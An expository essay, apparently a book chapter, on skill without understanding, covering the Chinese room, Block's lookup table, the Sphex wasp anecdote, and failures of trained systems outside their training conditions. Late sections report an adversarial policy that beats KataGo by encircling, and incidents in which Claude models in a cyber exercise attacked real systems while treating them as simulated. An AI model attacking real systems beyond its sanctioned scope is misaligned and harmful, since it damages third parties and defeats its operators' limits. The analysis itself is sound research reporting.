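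Many people reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stacks of characters and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it looks, because a system inside a person can do things that the person can't. A man's immune system, for example, can recognise a virus he has never heard of. Searle replied to a version of this point that the Chinese-processing part of the man would have only shapes to go on, but the original disagreement is about whether that rules out understanding.

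Dennett rejected all three premises. Against the first, he said that a program is only a pattern of marks until someone fixes at least some details of the machine it is to run on. He thought the second was true only of a program that is not running. Once a program runs on a fast enough machine, its states have functions, and in his view this is the only way anything comes to have meaning. The coin-accepting state of the drinks machine in Panama gets its meaning this way. He therefore also denied the third premise as Searle meant it, which was that a mind's contents have a meaning of their own that its owner knows directly.

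Dennett also held that speed is part of intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings can't look after itself. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the man in the room applies one rule a second, he will need about 32 million years to get through one second's worth. Readers imagine a man with a few baskets of paper, and they are probably right that he and his baskets don't understand Chinese, but nothing like that could hold a conversation. Dennett offered to bet that anything as quick-witted as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would turn out to have an organic brain controlling it. The point about speed is a good reason to distrust the picture, but it does not refute the second premise, since Searle could say that manipulating symbols faster is still only syntax.

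Dennett's more serious charge was that Searle's real subject was consciousness. The man in the Chinese room obviously lacks the *experience* of understanding Chinese, but Dennett objected that Searle never considered whether there might be understanding without that experience. Searle granted that a silicon device might control a body exactly as a brain does and yet have no mind. Dennett asked how anyone could then find out who has a mind, since for all we could tell, left-handed people might have brains that control their bodies without producing minds.

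Searle had already answered a similar objection by saying that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others. The distinction is fair, but it means that comprehension in his sense need not make a difference to what a creature does, so it couldn't explain why one clerk catches the misprint and the other doesn't.

### Block's table of replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He imagined a team of programmers who write out every possible conversation, up to an hour of typing, in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep that party's replies consistent, they might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each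 further remark, it finds one that matches the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. The thought experiment doesn't depend on what it feels like to be inside the machine.

The argument has three premises.

1. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is finite, so a complete list is possible in principle.
2. A machine that searched the list would respond sensibly to anything.
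3. The machine would have, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

Block concluded that intelligence depends on how responses come about as well as on the capacity to respond sensibly. He compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without any skill of his own. But Block thought a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems.

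Dennett's objection was that no such table could exist. In a passage quoted in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, he called it a "Giant Lookup Table fantasy", and the arithmetic is on his side. Block himself supplied some figures. Assume that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful English sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible strings is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

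The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The programmers can save space by storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say, as Block suggested in a second version. The table then has to cover only the possible sequences of the judge's fifty sentences, but there are still $10^{750}$ of them. Even a conversation with six remarks from the judge has $10^{90}$ possibilities, or ten billion for every atom. If the judge had just a million sensible things to say at each turn, the table would have more entries than there are atoms by the fourteenth turn.

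McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the judge longer messages. He assumed a limit of 500 characters and a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words, with a little room for new words and punctuation. This gives about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ possible messages. The observable universe has room for only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubes one Planck length across, and each would be far smaller than any particle. A table with only Aunt Bertha's first reply to each possible message would therefore not fit into the universe.

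Block had expected this objection and answered that he needed only a logical possibility, because his opponents were claiming to define intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. If they changed the definition to exclude methods that need impossible amounts of storage, they would be conceding that the inner process matters. He seems right about that. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test is open to the same counterexample, since the table could pass it.

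But Dennett's point still shows that behaviour can be evidence about the inner process, provided that the test covers far more cases than the system could store. No real system has room to store every reply it might need in a long conversation on any subject, so one that can keep up such a conversation must produce its replies in some way other than looking them up whole.

McDermott also attacked the third premise. He imagined that cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and that an automatic procedure then rewrote it as a giant table. No team of writers would have thought of the table's replies. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott saw no reason to rule out that the table is too. Block's defenders could say that any thinking took place before the table was finished, and that the table only replays it. Still, McDermott's case shows that the toaster comparison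 is persuasive partly because the replies in Block's machine so plainly come from the intelligence of its writers.

Any program on a machine of fixed size can in principle be turned into a table. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2024) argues that a language model with fixed weights is equivalent to a machine that follows a finite list of states and transitions, though the list would be astronomically long. So the fact that some table could imitate a language model, or any other system, is no objection to it, because what matters is how the system itself gets to its answers.

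### Four signs to look for

The ability and inner-model accounts both suggest signs of comprehension we could look for. The meaning account, at least in Searle's version, suggests none, and the signs from the other two accounts would not have changed his mind.

- A system that understands should cope with altered cases, such as minutes in place of ordinary numbers. This is direct evidence on the ability account. It is also indirect evidence of an inner model, if the testers know that the system has not met the altered case before.
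- It should notice its own errors, as the clerk who understands arithmetic would if she wrote 715. This again bears on the ability account. It counts for more if nobody has hinted that anything is wrong, since a system can learn to back down whenever someone challenges it.
- Its explanations should match what it actually does. A pupil who says that she adds by carrying ought to be slower at sums with more carrying in them. Giving an explanation is an ability, but checking it against the process bears on the inner-model account and often requires a look inside. People don't always pass this test either, because they are often wrong about why they did something.
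- Its mechanism should be small compared with the range of cases it handles. A table of products for the numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, and one for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly $10^{20}$. The method taught in schools needs only the one-digit products and a few rules. This bears on the inner-model account, because a small mechanism can cover so many cases only by exploiting some structure in the subject. It rules out a lookup table but does not establish comprehension, since a pocket calculator is just as economical.

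## The digger wasp and the idea of sphexish behaviour

The best-known example of skill without understanding comes from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), a popular book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. It describes how a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* provides for her young. She digs a burrow, stings a cricket, paralysing but not killing it, drags it in, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away for good. When the grubs hatch, they have fresh food.

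Before the wasp drags the cricket into her burrow, she leaves it on the threshold and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. She does this each time the cricket is moved. According to Wooldridge, she "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in", and on one occasion she repeated the routine forty times. He thought a computer scientist would recognise the pattern as a set of stored subroutines, each triggered by certain conditions in the input.

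Most people who know the anecdote got it from Dennett or from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Dennett first quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973 and was still referring to it thirty years later. Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour like the wasp's. In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the experiments had never given such a clear result.

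### What makes behaviour sphexish

Hofstadter described the opposite of sphexishness as a general sensitivity to patterns, which lets a creature notice that it is in a loop and break out. But many loops are harmless. Von Bülow (2004), in *Sphexishness and Capability*, notes that people breathe all day and go to bed every night, and have no reason to stop. A loop is a fault only when it works against the creature in it. We can therefore call behaviour sphexish if it meets four conditions.

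1. The routine works in its niche, meaning the range of conditions in which it evolved or in which training shaped it.
2. A cue sets it off.
3. The routine runs on whether or not it is achieving its purpose.
4. Repeated failure does not correct it.

The beavers that plastered Lars Wilsson's loudspeakers with mud met at least the first three criteria of the definition. Their routine works in rivers, the sound of running water triggers it, and they carried on although there was no leak to stop. The definition is not specific to animals, so it can also apply to trained networks that fail outside the conditions of their training.

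### What the experimenters saw

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He kept moving the cricket of a yellow-winged *Sphex* until he ran out of patience. Other wasps in the same colony behaved the same way, as did the next generation a year later. He then tried a colony some distance away. After two or three trials, a wasp there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, the wasps he tested in another place repeated the routine every time he moved the cricket.

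Fabre decided that the obstinate wasps were the normal ones and the others a clever minority. Keijzer notes that Fabre gave no reason for this, but it suited his general view. Fabre rejected evolution and believed that God had given each species a perfect, fixed instinct, which could not cope with anything artificial.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who were Darwinians, expected more variation. They repeated the test on a wasp of another species, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which hunts grasshoppers. On the first day she went through the routine four times after they moved her prey, and then dragged it in without visiting the burrow first. The next day she again skipped the visit after four moves, and on the last day of the experiment she skipped it after seven.

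Wooldridge probably knew about this. His book gave no source for the anecdote, but the references for that chapter include *The Science of Life* by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which tells it in very similar words. The same paragraph reports that the Peckhams' wasp was "not quite so automatic" and eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out both this result and Fabre's name. Omitting the name made the anecdote hard to check for readers who knew little about insects.

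Biologists went on using the test. Keijzer found later results by Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner, W. A. and L. Ribi, and Jane Brockmann.

| Experimenter | Species | What the wasps did when someone moved the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One repeated the visit 40 times; those in another colony stopped after a few trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | One wasp stopped after 4, 4 and 7 moves on different days |
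| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila pubescens* (under an older name) | Repeated the visit up to 20 times, then stopped |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Stopped after 3 or 4 times at most |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | Stopped after several times |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times and 10 stopped sooner |

Brockmann's study is the most careful of these. She put the prey in 15 places around the entrance, in random order, and finished by leaving it where the wasp had put it. Besides the wasps in the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Of the 14 wasps she retested, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. So wasps of this species do repeat the routine, and staying in the loop is about as common as breaking out.

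The visits may also be more useful than they look. Some of Teschner's wasps went into the burrow head first, turned round inside and came out facing the prey, ready to pull it in. A wasp that skipped the visit had to learn to turn round at the entrance instead. Teschner also mentioned parasites, which are common around the nests and give a wasp a reason to look again. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position was "almost certainly an adaptive response", because prey easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. She listed six natural reasons why the prey might be missing when the wasp comes out, for example because it slid down a sandy slope.

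Teschner watched one wasp, number 91, deal with this problem. Six times, the wasp's caterpillar slid down a steep slope before she could turn round and grab it. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle instead of the front, pulled it up until it lay above the opening, and held it back with her legs while she turned.

Some of Fabre's other experiments fit the definition of sphexishness better than the famous one. He waited until a wasp of another species was closing a burrow that held her prey and her egg, then took both away. She went in, came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. When he came back nearly a week later, she had not used it again. Another wasp, whose prey had no antennae for her to hold, would not drag it by a leg even when he put one under her jaws, and she eventually abandoned both prey and burrow. It is harder to see how these failures could be useful than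 how a second look inside the burrow could be, although the evidence for each is a few observations by a man who was looking for rigid instincts.

### Why people kept telling the story

In 2009, Keijzer found 967 web pages that mentioned *Sphex* together with Dennett or Hofstadter. Philosophers had repeated the anecdote in print for decades, nearly always taking it from Wooldridge. In 2007, Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the example although they knew it was doubtful, explaining in a footnote that the general idea was clear enough. An entomology course page, NC State University's *Case Study*, still presents Fabre's test as a classic illustration of innate behaviour and calls the wasp "highly rigid and stereotypic".

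Keijzer offers two compatible explanations. One is that the anecdote was useful to both sides of a disagreement about the mind, so neither had much reason to question its accuracy. Fabre used it to show that insects have mere instinct and differ in kind from human beings. Wooldridge and Dennett used it to show that apparently intelligent behaviour can be mechanical, and they thought this was true of human behaviour too.

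Keijzer's other explanation is about how people tell living agents from objects, which they do quickly and without reasoning. Even simple shapes moving on a screen can look alive. In a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, this impression faded when viewers could start the display themselves. Keijzer suggests that the wasp in the anecdote similarly seems to be an agent until the experimenter takes control of her, and then suddenly seems to be a machine. This would explain why the forty repetitions are so memorable and Brockmann's figures are not, but nobody has tested it on readers of the anecdote.

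### Nine nests at once

A digger wasp's ordinary work is more impressive than her performance in Fabre's test. *Ammophila pubescens*, a heathland species, digs a separate burrow for each of her young and keeps several in use at once. She stocks each with one caterpillar, lays an egg on it and covers the entrance. Two to seven days later she checks inside, and if the larva is alive she brings up to eight more caterpillars. Then she seals the nest for good.

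Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied these wasps in Surrey and published their results in *Current Biology* in 2025. A mother could keep track of up to nine nests in bare sand that often held hundreds of other females' nests. According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Mothers generally fed their young in order of age. The Cosmos article *You probably don't want to know this, but wasp mums have remarkable memory* reports that they chose the eldest's nest 81% of the time, whereas picking at random from even three nests would be right a third of the time.

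If a mother found a larva dead, she laid a new egg in that nest and moved it to the back of the queue. She made more mistakes when she had more young or when a death had changed the order. The researchers also swapped the nest plugs for ones made by other females. The mothers still found their nests without hesitating, so they were not recognising their own plugs. They probably use landmarks such as stones.

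In another test, the researchers swapped the first caterpillar for a larger or smaller one while the mother was preparing her burrow. Mothers whose young had started with a larger caterpillar waited longer before bringing more, and used the time to start other nests. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, the mothers went back and checked what the larva needed, but relied on memory when another look would have exposed their young to parasites. Field told reporters instead that the wasps remember "what they fed them".

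Baerends had already shown that a single inspection of the nest was enough for a wasp to adjust how much food she brought. He gave his wasps plaster nests that he could open to change the number of caterpillars inside. The effect of an inspection lasted for the rest of the day and even into the next.

A newer experiment on the same species is harder to interpret. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at different stages of nesting. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Just afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. They conclude that the decision depends on what the wasp learns inside the burrow. But they did not vary what was in the burrows, and a fixed routine of inspecting and then feeding would give the same result.

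The wasps also overlook some of what is in their nests. Rosenheim (2021) cites an experiment in which *A. pubescens* mothers failed to recognise parasites newly deposited there. Digger wasps also replace the eggs in each other's nests with their own, and Field, Accleton and Foster (2018), in *Crozier's Effect and the Acceptance of Intraspecific Brood Parasites*, found that the owners reject the foreign eggs only some of the time. This may be less of a mistake than it seems, because rejecting an egg wastes more of the mother's effort than accepting one. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (2025) reports that mothers of another wasp species seemed to give each of their young a fixed quantity of food without checking how much was already there.

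### What one can infer from the wasp

We can reasonably infer that an animal does not understand a routine it keeps repeating if the routine is useless in the circumstances and the animal is able to do something better. The wasp that sealed an empty burrow had just been inside it and could have flown off to hunt, so she probably did not grasp what sealing is for. The loop with the cricket is weaker evidence, because visiting the burrow may help a wasp to turn round or to find a parasite. Even useless repetition isn't proof, since a person who compulsively checks the front door can still understand how locks work.

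One such failure does not show that an animal is rigid in general, though the philosopher Kim Sterelny drew that inference in 1990 when he wrote that *Sphex* has "a single, invariable behaviour pattern". *A. pubescens* is the clearest counterexample, because the species that went back into its burrow up to twenty times in Baerends's test also keeps nine nests in order. Baerends thought that a wasp's internal state limits what she can do next. While she is drawing in a caterpillar she has only a few possible movements, but at other times she has many more. The same piece of behaviour can also be rigid in its order and flexible in its details. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* reports that tadpoles on a frog's back set off a fixed sequence in which the frog travels, inspects a pool and drops them off, although it finds the pool from long-term memory.

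We can't infer understanding from flexibility either. Field doesn't know how the wasps manage their schedule, but they might do it without knowing anything about starvation. If a mother remembered the order in which she last laid an egg in each nest, she could feed the oldest offspring first, and a nest with a replacement egg would go to the back of the queue. The caterpillar test shows how a check at the right moment can replace a calculation. A wasp may not need insight to break out of Fabre's loop either, because her urge to go inside might weaken each time. The Peckhams' wasp needed more trials on the last day than on the first, so she showed no sign of having worked out the trick. A better test would be to wait until a wasp has stopped visiting and then let her see a parasitic fly enter the burrow. If she visits because of parasites, she should start again.

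Wasp 91 is the best candidate for something more than sphexish behaviour, because she used a new method that suited her problem. But Teschner saw this only once, and the wasp may have found the method by chance.

The evidence counts against Dennett's use of the wasp as a typical insect, but it doesn't undermine his claim that skill can exist without understanding, which the cuckoo chick supports just as well. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he described insects' routines as "relatively rigid and tropistic", meaning automatic responses to a stimulus, and gave "sphexish" as another word for this. The wasps that biologists observed were rigid in some tasks and adaptable in others, which fits better with his view that comprehension comes in degrees.

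### Are people sphexish?

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the wasp to describe a common fear about free will. If her apparently thoughtful behaviour is really mechanical, then perhaps ours is too, and a cleverer experimenter could show it. Yee (1993), reviewing the book, gives Dennett's basic thesis as the claim that "bogeymen" have caused most of the fuss about free will. According to Brincker's *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, Dennett answered the fear by defining free will as the ability to anticipate events and to control things flexibly in the light of one's preferences and deliberations. He held that this is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens.

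On this account, a mechanism need not be sphexish. A chess program is a mechanism, but it can reject a move because the move would lose its queen. The important question about people is how often they notice that what they are doing isn't working and change it, and the answer varies a lot from one part of life to another.

Von Bülow thinks human sphexishness is very common. His examples include people who are always late, who watch television for too long and regret it every time, or who repeatedly take on more work than they can finish. He also imagines Otto, who is in love with Anna but keeps failing to ring her and tell her. Otto knows how to use a telephone and how to say the words. Von Bülow calls him technically capable of making the call, because he would make it if he saw his situation differently, but practically incapable, because he never does. Von Bülow finds Otto's sphexishness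 interesting, but calls the wasp's "boring" because she can't learn from her mistakes at all.

That contrast relies on Wooldridge's version of the facts. Von Bülow identifies the wasp as *Sphex ichneumoneus*, the species in which the Peckhams and Brockmann saw wasps break out of the loop. If some of these wasps can stop, the ability to change does not distinguish Otto from the wasp.

A better contrast is the help available to each. Otto can describe his own loop, which no wasp can do, and a friend can point it out if he hasn't noticed it. People can also use tools to get round a habit they have failed to break, as when someone who is always late sets the clock ten minutes fast.

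## How trained systems fail outside the conditions they were trained for

Developers usually know only roughly where a trained network's niche ends. The four conditions for sphexish behaviour apply to networks as well as to wasps, but the last, that repeated failure does not correct the routine, needs a qualification. A network with fixed weights can correct itself within a game or a conversation, but on its own it retains nothing for the next one.

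### Encircled stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

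In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which they judged KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when each move takes KataGo over an hour on high-end home hardware. Yet the attacking program loses to human amateurs.

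*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attacker beats KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring at many points but does not. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the ring.

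The blind spot is narrow. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer noted that the program consistently fails at life-and-death problems when there is a large ring on the board, though it solves similar problems without one. People can exploit this without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

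This case clearly meets all four conditions. KataGo's method of judging whether a group is safe works in ordinary games, but something about the appearance of a large ring makes it judge the ring safe too. It keeps that judgment while the attacker closes in, and it still made the same mistake in the thousandth game. More search helps, so the fault is not absolute. KataGo is flexible outside this kind of position, much like the wasp that repeats the same routine at her burrow yet keeps nine nests in order.

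KataGo's developer then tried to train the program to resist the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started with the encircling attack already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by encircling.

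In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained the attacker and the defender in turn against each other, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

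| Defence | What the new attacker did | Visits by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on prepared positions, to December 2023 | Induced KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Encircled a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encircled a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Encircled a long ring, leaving many of its own stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
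| Transformer network | Encircled a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Defending against an attack that stayed the same was easy, but the defences failed against new variants of the ring. Human players see the variants as much alike and find them about equally easy to stop, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can explain the defence to a novice. The defended programs had seen many examples in which the ring decided the game but hadn't learned what the examples had in common.

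Rare shapes other than rings also cause trouble. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports a network misjudging a problem that depends on *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets some stones be captured in order to capture the captors. The suggested reason is again that the pattern is too rare in the training data. The weakness also appears in other games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), programs that had learned poker and other games by self-play did badly when an opponent could take away some of their options at important moments, and extended training didn't restore their performance.

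### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, there are ten peaches, someone takes seven, and you have to explain how you now have seven. The answer is that you took them. If the riddle is changed so that you start with ten peaches and lose three, simple subtraction explains why you have seven.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) paired 30 riddles from the internet with versions in which they had changed a few words. They gave all 60 items to nine language models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave six items each to 100 people. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. In nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model gave a clever reinterpretation that the question didn't need.

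The best evidence that the models were recalling answers comes from a separate check, in which the researchers showed each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, a pattern that general weakness at reasoning wouldn't produce.

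The comparison with people is less convincing. The 100 participants had rarely seen the riddles before (the researchers dropped only eight of 600 answers for that reason), so they had no memorized answers to mislead them. People who know the riddles by heart would make a fairer comparison. All nine models also answered without extended reasoning, though many of them are capable of it.

Another possible explanation is that a model treats the change as a typing error and answers the question it infers the user meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this on 158 subtly altered school-level problems. Mistral-Large-2, for example, scored 62 out of 100 on the originals and 18 on the altered versions. Telling it that the problems were correct as written raised its score on the altered versions only to 23.

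The altered riddles meet the first three conditions. Looking for a trick is the right approach to most riddles, the form of the question triggers the search, and the model searches even when there is no trick. The fourth condition is untested, because the model got each question in a fresh conversation and was never told that its answer was wrong.

Whether current models still fail depends on the model and the question. Even in the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually stopped looking for a trick when there was none. In *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), a small personal test from May, only a handful of 94 short prompts, including modified riddles, still separated the GPT and Claude models. Models have also become strong on unmodified puzzles. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Puzzling-Bench* that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255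 puzzles written by people for a puzzle website.

A question that spread online in February 2026 shows that such failures persist. Should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many chatbots recommended walking. One reply reproduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) states that driving such a short distance is inefficient, but doesn't mention that the car has to be there.

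Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, saw that a correct answer to the walk-or-drive question proves little, since a model that always recommends driving also gets it right. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions, one with a hidden requirement and one without. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. They score a model by taking the share of its answers that respect the requirement when it applies and subtracting the share that respect it when it doesn't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the requirement gets 0.

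Human raters scored 0.867. Of ten models tested in July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.816 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.610. The human score is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. The best model did about as well as people, and most of the others erred by applying requirements that weren't there. The models still did poorly on questions like the original one. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

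### Agents that carry on

An agent has more chances to get stuck than a chatbot, because each of its actions becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. Early language models often got stuck repeating a sentence, and each repetition made another more likely. In early 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time. Every model had runs that went off course, and some ended in loops from which the model rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report to the FBI the two-dollar daily fee that was still being charged.

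Those loops meet all four conditions, but the models are old, and agents that finish a week's work can't be getting stuck this often. A harness can also stop a run when the model keeps repeating an action, but that correction comes from outside the model. Milder lapses have persisted in newer models. SciTechDaily reports on work led by Suketu Patel using the Stroop task, a classic test of attention in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. As the task became longer and more demanding, advanced models often went back to giving the wrong response, whereas people stayed on task.

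The most serious case comes from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four incidents, Claude models were given the exercise of breaking into a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's first account, in July, said that the models had treated these systems as part of the exercise, but the later investigation found that account too generous to the models.

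The investigators concentrated on Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. They showed each piece of evidence it had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real after about 1% of its actions. It explained most of the rest as features of an elaborate simulation. For example, when outside security scanners reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted actors.

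The model could therefore recognise the evidence but didn't use it in context, and it became less likely to recognise it the longer it carried on. When investigators paused the record shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked whether it might be affecting real systems, up to 88% of its answers admitted the possibility, but almost none did hundreds of actions later. Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

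Much of this behavior looks sphexish. Treating everything as part of the exercise is correct in an ordinary test. The opening instructions triggered this response, and the model persisted in it despite a long series of contrary signs. But one plain statement that a system was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route, although in 22% of trials it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The behavior therefore only partly meets the fourth condition.

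The misreading also seems not to have been the only problem. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replies conceding that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. The wasp has no such information to disregard. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, because it assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic's word, "recklessness", describes that better than "sphexish" does.

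### Why training leaves the wrong cue in place

Fodor's frog, which eats equally well whether it snaps at flies or at small black things, is a fair picture of a network in training. Suppose that two rules, $f$ and $g$, give the same answer to every training example $x_i$. If $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ measures the error, then

$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \sum_i \ell(g(x_i), y_i)$$

Training reduces a network's total error on the training examples, so it doesn't favour the right rule over a wrong one that fits those examples equally well. The network learns whichever rule is easier for it to reach. Researchers call the wrong rule a shortcut. If the two rules disagree on one training example in ten thousand, training favours the right one only very slightly, and the network can still learn a shortcut that is slightly easier.

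In Go, the pressure was weak because rings rarely came up. KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned to judge a group's safety from local patterns, using a method that failed for larger groups. The transformer was also defeated, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots never exposes a program's weaknesses. This is still a guess, because they didn't train a comparable program any other way.

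Tests can sometimes show that a network is using a cue in place of the condition that matters. In Go, stones are in atari when they have exactly one liberty (adjacent empty point) left, so the opponent can capture them next turn. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) gave a language model 1,000 pairs of positions that differed by a local change, so that the same move was atari in one but not in the other. The model got both right in 14.6% of the pairs and answered "atari" to both in 58.1%. Apparently, it had learned features that usually go with few liberties and did not reliably check whether there was exactly one.

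The car-wash question allows a finer measurement. Li and colleagues took seven models with public weights and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance $d$ they calculated a score $s(d)$, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so that a positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. A model that took proper account of the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. What they found was closer to

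$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number. The need for the car nudged every model towards driving, but distance went on shaping the answer as if the trip were for coffee. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking in the first place. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, and a shift of about −2.5 was enough to take it below zero.

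Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the simulation incidents and found no single cause. The same explanation might seem to apply here, because realistic details are common in cybersecurity exercises, so a realistic system in a model's past tests would usually have been a simulated one. But although the bias appeared during reinforcement learning, it didn't become more frequent as training went on. One would expect an increase if training had directly rewarded it.

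### People have habits too

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. They could get 100 units from jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units by filling the largest and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, he gave them jars holding 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. Most people used the old method, which still worked, though they could have just filled the first jar and poured off 3. When he then set a problem that only the short method could solve, many of them failed, while people who hadn't practised the long method found it easy.

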